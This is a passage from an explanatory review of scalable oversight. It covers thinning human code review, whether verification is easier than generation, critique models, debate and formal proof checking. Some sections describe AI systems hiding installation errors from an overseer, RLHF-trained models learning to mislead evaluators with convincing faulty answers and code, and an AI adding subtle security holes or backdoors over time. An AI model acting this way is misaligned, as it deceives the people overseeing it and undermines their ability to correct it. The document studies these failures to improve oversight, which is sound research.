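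By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
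|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those dates, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

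Other data show a similar decline. In the 224 organisations that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers, people typically reviewed pull requests made with AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for pull requests made with AI, and to 46 percent for the rest. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

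At the company, the thinner review had no obvious effect on two common measures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and so did the share that undid earlier changes (reverts). He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is poor evidence of quality, because reviewers decide what gets merged and review had become more lenient or automatic. Reverts are better evidence, since more faulty code should lead to more of them. They therefore see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out defects or maintenance problems that had not yet led to a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole, but the data do not show whether the bugs were old or new.

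A stable revert rate also does not show that the remaining reviews worked well. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have prevented many reverts. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault in it, and by April 2026 far more of the code had reached the program without a second person looking at it.

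## When do overseers fail to see that something is wrong?

An overseer can look closely at a system's work and still miss what is wrong with it. Many plans for overseeing capable AI systems assume that judging work is easier than doing it, and that such misses will therefore be rare enough to manage.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. (Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.) Football fans can see who is winning, although few of them could play at that level. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the work takes, and Leike argues that promotions and dismissals would be essentially random if such judgements did not work.

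He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet separate review committees agree on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them, and because two committees can both admire a bad paper.

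Puzzles are a clearer case. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but hardly any time to check, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP. Most of them believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, and Leike counts this as formal support for his claim.

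John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about learning from comparisons, to whether people can generally check solutions easily. If they can, they can delegate almost any work to AI systems, but if they can't, delegation may fail without anyone noticing.

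The mathematical argument against Leike's claim is that NP can't be used to show that checking is easy in general, because it contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be much harder than doing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

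A smaller example is the number 3,599. A person can multiply the primes 59 and 61 to get it in seconds, but someone who sees only the result has to factor it to check that it is the product of two primes. No known method is fast enough to do this when the primes have several hundred digits.

The overseer can ask for evidence. If the author gives her the two factors, she can multiply them herself. If she can't tell whether a program will stop, she can ask for a simpler one. This works as long as she notices that she doesn't understand what she has been given, so it doesn't protect her from a harmful program that looks obviously harmless.

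Even if Leike is right that judging work is easier than doing it, judging can still be too hard for the overseer to get right. Judging a refrigerator is much easier than building one, for example, but a buyer can still miss a slow leak of harmful gas.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

It is harder for an overseer to certify a piece of work than to reject it, because she has to rule out every flaw it could have instead of finding just one.

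A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has $2^{64}$ possible pairs of inputs. Anyone can quickly confirm that it gets a particular pair wrong, but testing every pair at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A mathematical proof can cover all the pairs at once. But someone must first state exactly what the program should do, and for most software that can take as much work as writing the software itself.

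Human reviewers have the same difficulty. Suppose a report contains ten flaws and a reviewer notices each independently with probability 0.7. Her chance of finding at least one is $1-0.3^{10}$, or more than 99.99 percent, but her chance of finding all ten is $0.7^{10}$, or less than 3 percent. She will almost certainly reject the report, which is enough to deter a careless author or to give a learner a useful penalty. But if any of the ten could cause a catastrophe, she can't safely approve the report even after the author corrects the flaws she found.

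Wei gives a website like Instagram as another example, since a team needs years to build it but anyone can quickly check that it works. A visitor can check that the photos load, but this won't tell her whether the site stores her password unprotected.

Leike lists his own exceptions to the rule that judging work is easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Code that may contain malicious parts is hard to judge because the reviewer can't safely run it, and rewriting the program may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A malicious AI system could also plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

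In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) says that evaluation is easier than generation, particularly for alignment research. He concedes in the same talk that good or correct alignment research is very difficult to define, and that there is often no known right answer. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he observes that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Many methods for assisting overseers are based on this idea.

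Training can make flaws harder to find than they would be in ordinary work. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting for work that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a misleading result gets the same approval as a good one and is easier to produce, a learner that searches for approval is likely to find the misleading one.

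### When the overseer can't see the relevant facts

The simulated gripper in OpenAI's early experiments learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to grasp the object. The evaluators knew what grasping was, and lacked only the gripper's depth relative to the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people compare behaviour they only partly see. In one example, an AI assistant is meant to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards, and the overseer sees only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it and let the log report any error, or attempt it and suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the overseer can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a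 failure.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0 and a failure reported in the log −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't find out about it. Attempts succeed half the time, and the overseer thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a skipped installation or a hidden failure. She therefore values an empty log at $0.5\times0+0.5\times(-6)=-3$.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the overseer sees it |
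|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
| Installs and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the overseer, although reporting them is best, so training on her comparisons teaches the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues found the same result in a simulation with these two probabilities, where the overseer also overestimated the assistant's performance by 1.5 on average.

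The overseer in this example is quite suspicious, since she thinks half of all empty logs conceal a failure. Honest reporting would look better to her only if she thought the share was above five in six.

More suspicion can instead lead training to favour the wrong attempts. Suppose attempts succeed only one time in ten, and she is 90 percent sure that an empty log conceals a failure. Skipping the installation is now the best choice and is worth 0, but she values it at −5.4 because the log is empty. Attempting it and reporting errors is worth −3.9, and she values it correctly because she can see what happened. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

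Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these problems must occur whenever partial information leads training to the wrong policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value as the overseer sees it. Let $E^{+}(\pi)$ be the average amount by which she overestimates its runs, and $E^{-}(\pi)$ the average amount by which she underestimates them, with zero for runs where she makes no such error. Then

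$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi).$$

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better to the overseer than the best policy but is really worse. Compared with the best policy, its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so $E^{+}-E^{-}$, her overestimation minus her underestimation, must be higher. Either she overestimates the learner more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or she underestimates it less at the expense of its performance, which they call overjustification. A doctoral student overjustifies if he spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's.

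The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that training has unlimited comparisons and that the overseer errs only in the usual random way. Lang and colleagues regard this model of human error as optimistic. They also note that the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would disappear if the overseer knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but an overseer who knew that would have little need to read the log.

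### When the overseer lacks the knowledge or the time

Overseers can also misjudge work even when they have all the facts in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people check work that a language model produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, evaluated it with access to the passage and three minutes for each question. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

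Wen and colleagues knew the right verdicts. They used the consensus of several people who had read the passages without a time limit, and a much larger set of tests for the programs. They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of visitors to a public website that compares chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

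| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. When a model was trained with the reward model that had learned from judgements of arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They put in as much effort as they had before training, still using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

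The models' mistakes had become harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up or picked selectively was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. These programs could pass every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded truly correct answers instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

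*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for these experiments. The reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In those cases the model couldn't work out the right answer from the passage and could learn only to sound right.

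Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain why the original model got worse.

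*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long sources either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. But their paper describes the set-up as standard and doesn't mention these restrictions.

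The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers. It has much less bearing on how well people judge such answers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. In the original tests, evaluators with the passage in front of them still accepted about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The critique also affects the programming result less, because Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training. However, about a third of the programming task descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

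An experiment that Leike describes in his 2024 talk suggests that misleading rewards are not the only reason overseers miss errors. A model learned to solve school mathematics problems through training that rewarded only correctness, not persuasiveness. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

These studies do not show how much more an overseer would need to know. Wen and colleagues did not test more skilled evaluators or longer time limits. The correct answers to their reading questions came from people who had read without a time limit, so more time alone might have prevented many of the mistakes.

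### When the harm comes too late

An overseer who has all the available information can still fail to recognise a mistake because its consequences lie far in the future. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many professionals would have approved of an investment strategy built on mortgage securities, which paid steady interest and seemed low-risk. A learner trained on their approval would have learned to buy more of these securities.

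When the harm finally appears, the overseer knows that something went wrong but not which step caused it. Finding that step is easy if the failure is locally avoidable, because the step comes just before the failure. Otherwise the learning algorithm has to pass the penalty back through every step between the mistake and the harm. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for their robot arm, a choice made a minute before an intervention receives only $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2 percent, of the penalty.

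A discount factor closer to 1 would keep the penalty from fading, but the learner would still have to find the step responsible. Suppose one kind of step raises the chance of a later failure from 1 to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, a standard statistical test needs about 2,300 runs with the step and as many without it. That is feasible for a simulated robot but not for an investment strategy or a new medicine, where each run may take years.

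Leike also worries that an AI system that writes software could add subtle security holes one at a time and exploit them only once it had enough. Even without such a plan, hundreds of changes that each looked fine to a reviewer can make a program hard to maintain. He and his colleagues could not rule this out at the company they studied.

It is hard to measure how often overseers miss such harm. Most of the experiments described so far can't show it, because participants judged robot movements that lasted seconds or answers they could read in a few minutes.

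### Can training allow for what the overseer doesn't know?

One way to learn from unreliable overseers is to account for when they are likely to make mistakes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes this for comparisons. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for predicting people's choices, to account for how well each annotator's choice is likely to match what they value. For example, an annotator who cares about accuracy may still choose the longer answer because she can't check the facts.

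*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a simple way to make this adjustment. In the formula, it multiplies $\Delta r$, the amount by which the first answer is really better than the second, by a number $\beta$ for the annotator's ability. An annotator with $\beta=0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ is almost always right. If $\Delta r$ is 2, an annotator with $\beta=1$ picks the better answer 88 percent of the time, but one with $\beta=0.1$ does so only 55 percent of the time. If the same person has a $\beta$ of 1 for tone and 0.1 for medicine, and these values are known, training can rely on her judgments about tone and largely disregard those about medicine.

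This formula assumes that an annotator who knows little guesses at random. Some annotators are wrong more often than right, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes an older formula that covers them. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $q$ for the probability that the annotator reports the choice her judgement supports,

$$P(\text{first answer preferred})=q\,\sigma(\Delta r)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta r).$$

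At $q=0.5$ her answers contain no information. At $q=0$ they are as useful as at $q=1$, because the learner can simply reverse them.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports a test in which annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback. Preference models adjusted for this gave more weight to important features, such as factual accuracy, than models trained by existing methods did. But a preference model can give accuracy more weight without being able to identify which statements are accurate.

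The learner also has to find out how reliable each annotator is. *REALM* (2026) presents a method that estimates each annotator's expertise as a single number during training, without any known correct answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 tests. On four sets of questions with several possible answers, it estimated the reliable annotator's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. On a set of questions with only two possible answers, the estimate fell as low as 0.28. A comparison also has only two possible answers, so reliability may be hard to estimate from comparisons, the kind of feedback where the estimate is most needed.

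Without known answers, such a method can judge annotators only by how well their answers agree. If most of them fall for the same persuasive argument, the method may rate the few who see through it as unreliable. The study by Wen and colleagues comes close to this case. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers, so a majority vote would often have accepted them too.

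Lang and colleagues tested an ideal version of this approach in simulation by telling the learner exactly what the overseer believes when she reads each log. Ordinary training had not found the best policy in any of four cases. This version found it in three, although they attributed one of those to luck. In practice, somebody would have to work out the overseer's beliefs, and these vary between overseers. Small mistakes about her beliefs do little damage, but only if her feedback contains enough information to determine what she values.

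In the fourth case, the assistant went on hiding its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the overseer's choices reveal only the average value she gives to the two kinds of success. The learner can assign any value to success with suppressed messages, as long as it adjusts the value of success without them to keep the average the same. No number of further comparisons based on the same logs would correct this.

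## Can assistance let people judge work they could not do?

Someone who can't judge work alone may still be able to judge it with help. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that AI progress lets systems do harder tasks but doesn't enable people to reliably evaluate harder tasks. He therefore wants AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems' work. Such help usually works by replacing the overseer's question with an easier one.

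### Confirming a flaw instead of finding it

If a model writes a critique of the work, the overseer only has to confirm a flaw rather than find it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. Labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

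The assisted labellers listed about 50 percent more faults, but people who accept whatever a model suggests would also list more. The researchers therefore had writers plant a hard-to-spot flaw in their summaries and record what it was. The writers later judged which of the labellers' critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
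| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The longer lists were therefore about as reliable as the short ones. But the labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, so critiques like these help more with rejecting a bad summary than with confirming that a summary is good.

The labellers could check every critique against the text, and people from the same pool wrote summaries themselves, so the help mostly made up for limited care, not missing knowledge. It was also limited to flaws the model explained, because an overseer can't confirm a flaw that the model detects but doesn't put into words. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws catches up with their ability to recognise flawed answers as models get larger.

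### Real bugs and invented ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied computer programs instead of summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know of some bugs in advance. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers then used RLHF on these rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

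CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases.

CriticGPT also raised trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that contained more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could make critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

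To delete an invented bug, however, a reviewer has to know that it isn't real. Some contractors did not know the Python libraries a program used, so they may have been unable to tell a true warning about a library from a false one without looking it up.

The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the critique together, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers and its critiques may have swayed some contractors.

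The programs were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also assumed, without testing it, that better reviews would lead to better-trained models.

### When help mainly adds confidence

An early experiment seemed to show that people could get good answers with help from an unreliable chat assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had people answer difficult questions while talking to a language model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

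Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest, which can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never judges the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the others from four options, and the model is right 70 percent of the time on any question. On average, the person alone would get 55 right and the model alone 70, but a person who copied the model on the 60 unknown questions would get 82.

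| Strategy | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 + 15 = 55 |
| Model alone | 70 |
| Person answers what she knows and copies the rest | 40 + 42 = 82 |

The advantage comes entirely from questions that she can answer and the model gets wrong. It shrinks as models get more of these questions right, and once a model gets them all right, she does just as well by copying all its answers.

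Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In one, 192 people worked on specialised questions that the model answered correctly 75 percent of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In the other study, people researched the model's long answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Neither form of help gave an overall advantage, though reading both sides did improve accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong. In the second study, both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

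What an AI assistant shows people can matter as much as how good it is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking facts with an AI system that was more accurate than a typical human checker. When the system displayed its verdict, confidence and an explanation, people relied on it too much. When it displayed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. Showing only this material leaves the judgement to the overseer, who has to know enough to weigh the evidence.

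A shared critique can also make several overseers think alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-generated critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With a single paper, nobody can tell whether the critique corrected the four raters' judgment or anchored it. Either way, people who rely on the same critique don't provide independent opinions.

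### Building up from simpler judgements

An overseer who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018, applies this idea repeatedly.

1. People judge a simple task, and a reward model learns from their judgements.
2. The reward model trains an assistant to do that task.
3. The assistant helps people judge a harder task.
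4. These judgements train the next reward model, and the cycle repeats.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement. To approve a bridge, for instance, an overseer could have one assistant check the load calculation, another the soil survey and a third the costs. She would need to know which checks the bridge needs and what their results mean together, but not how to do the checks herself.

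The method assumes that people can judge the assistance more easily than the original work. Errors also accumulate. If a verdict depends on 20 independent checks, each right 95 percent of the time, all 20 are right only 36 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues regard a critique as the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they do not know whether critiques would work for further steps.

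Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate how many steps such a chain should have. They treat oversight as a game between players with Elo ratings, as in chess. A trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step.

Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and overseeing is easy enough to be worth 400 points to whoever does it. With one step, the two effects cancel and oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a net advantage of 200 points each time, so the chance that both steps succeed is

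$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{-200/400}}\right)^2\approx 0.76^2\approx 0.58 .$$

With four steps, each step is more likely to succeed, at 85 percent, but the chance that all four succeed falls to 52 percent. Adding intermediate overseers therefore helps only up to a point.

### When people can read only a page at a time

Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a learner can achieve if people give reliable feedback only on outputs below a certain size. In their example, one policy chooses the arguments for an argumentative essay, and others write them out. With $H_h$ arguments of $H_l$ words each, the essay has $H_hH_l$ words, but people can judge only pieces of up to $\max(H_h,H_l)$ units. If the essay has ten arguments of 200 words each, a labeller can judge one written-out argument or an outline of ten points,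 but not all 2,000 words.

The main danger is that a section reads well but fails to make the argument that the next section builds on. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching the section's goal to the labeller's ordinary reward:

$$r_l=r+\kappa\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the section ends at its goal}],\qquad \kappa\ge 2H_hH_l .$$

In the example, the bonus is at least 4,000. Ordinary rewards are at most 1 per word, so even a very well-written essay can earn no more than 2,000 from them, which is too little to make up for missing the point.

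If labellers give numerical scores, they only ever have to judge single sections. Over $K$ essays, the learner's total shortfall from the best essays of this structure is at most about

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\Big(R_{N(s,a)}+H_hH_l\sqrt{N(s,a)}\Big).$$

Here $(s,a)$ is one writing task (the essay so far and the argument to add), $N(s,a)$ is how often the learner has practised it, and $R_{N(s,a)}$ bounds the learner's total shortfall on that task. The formula omits constants and logarithms. Losses from different sections add up instead of multiplying, and with a standard learning algorithm the total grows with $\sqrt{K}$. Quadrupling the number of essays therefore halves the guaranteed limit on the average loss per essay.

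The guarantee holds only if every argument can be written out with certainty within the word limit, and if someone supplies the rule that turns a choice such as "add an argument from cost" into a goal for the section. The learner then comes close to the best essay that this rule allows, which may be poor. Yan and Lipton reply that people often know good goals because they write from outlines themselves, but this is less reassuring for work that nobody knows how to do.

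If labellers only make comparisons, judging sections may not be enough. They can say which of two versions of the cost argument is better, but this doesn't show whether the essay should argue from cost or from safety. Somebody then has to compare outlines, and Yan and Lipton consider two ways to do it.

| Question about two outlines | What the labeller must know | Section comparisons needed to halve their part of the error |
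|---|---|---|
| Which is better as the learner would write it now? | How well the learner currently writes each kind of section | 4 times as many |
| Which is better if every section is perfect? | What a perfect version of each section would contribute | 16 times as many |

The second question spares her from following the learner's progress, but her answers are biased because the learner's sections are not perfect. With either question, a flaw can also involve more than one section. The model lets the reward for a section depend on everything before it, but someone who reads 200 words at a time may not notice that section nine contradicts section two. The analysis is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show how often real labellers would miss this.

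### Judging a debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system judges which is right. Each debater has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge can decide without already knowing the answer or finding the flaws alone. The judge must still recognise which argument holds up against the objections, and the method works only if the true answer is easier to defend than the false one.

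Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements.

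| What the judge had | Right before | Right after | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Judges became more accurate after a debate but not after advice from a single adviser. They started below the 50 percent accuracy expected from random guessing, and even after a debate they were wrong 42 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, but a $p$-value of 1.0 does not support that conclusion.

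Weaker AI judges are not a dependable substitute for people. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0, although the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, correct judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than mistaken ones corrected theirs, but the opposite happened in diverse panels.

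In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without this advantage, it did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate was the most successful of the four oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, for a given gap in ratings between the overseer and the overseen system. In all four games, success became rarer as the overseen system grew stronger.

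### What if the AI is simply more persuasive?

A judge who can't check the facts may side with whoever argues better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI systems are in almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted people's views 4.6 points less on a 100-point scale than the AI systems did. After about eight hours of coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind.

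The AI systems' advantage came largely from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also failed to notice falsehoods, as their feeling that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation ($r=0.05$) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

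This is a problem for an overseer who listens to one AI system, as the participants with a single adviser did. It is weaker evidence about debate, because nobody argued back in these conversations. When two equally persuasive systems oppose each other, their skill should partly cancel out, and each can point out the other's false claims. The judge still has to decide whom to believe about each claim, which may be difficult for people who hardly notice falsehoods. Short turns, like those in the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments, may help the judge by preventing either side from winning just by saying more. The policy questions also mostly concerned opinions, so the results don't show how easily an AI system could win a debate for a false answer.

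The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had not been trained to win debates. Training could make them better at finding each other's mistakes or at exploiting the judge, and the researchers' review cites evidence of both. In one study, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced exploitation of the reward compared with a standard method.

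Another option is to change the debaters' task. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement, somewhat as people do with a mediator. Judges' accuracy rose by 12.9 percent on average.

### Letting a machine check the proof

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes avoid judging the argument. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. The author has to write the proof in a formal language and label any unproved step "sorry". If the program accepts the proof, the overseer doesn't need to consider how persuasive or capable the author is.

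Without such a check, new mathematics is hard to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. According to the company, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people wrote them up with its help, and it then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript has 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the placeholder for an unproved step.

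A reader who trusts the checker doesn't have to follow 249 pages of argument, but she does have to know that the formal statement, including every definition it uses, matches what the mathematicians meant. This can go wrong in ways that a beginner would miss. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. If someone records a firm's income and costs as natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that income minus costs is never negative, even for a firm that makes a loss.

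She should also check which axioms the proof assumes, since a false one could make anything provable. Both checks usually involve much less reading than the proof, but they require expertise in the subject and in the formal language. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem is new or interesting. Most other work, such as medical advice or a research plan, has no formal statement that a machine could check.

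### Experts who had done the work themselves

In AI research, a program can test whether code runs or a score improves, but not whether an experiment answers the question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose graders who already knew the questions well. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

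The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents chose data and experiments without good reason and drew conclusions that did not follow from their evidence. For example, they dismissed promising hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all the same failures on one of the questions.

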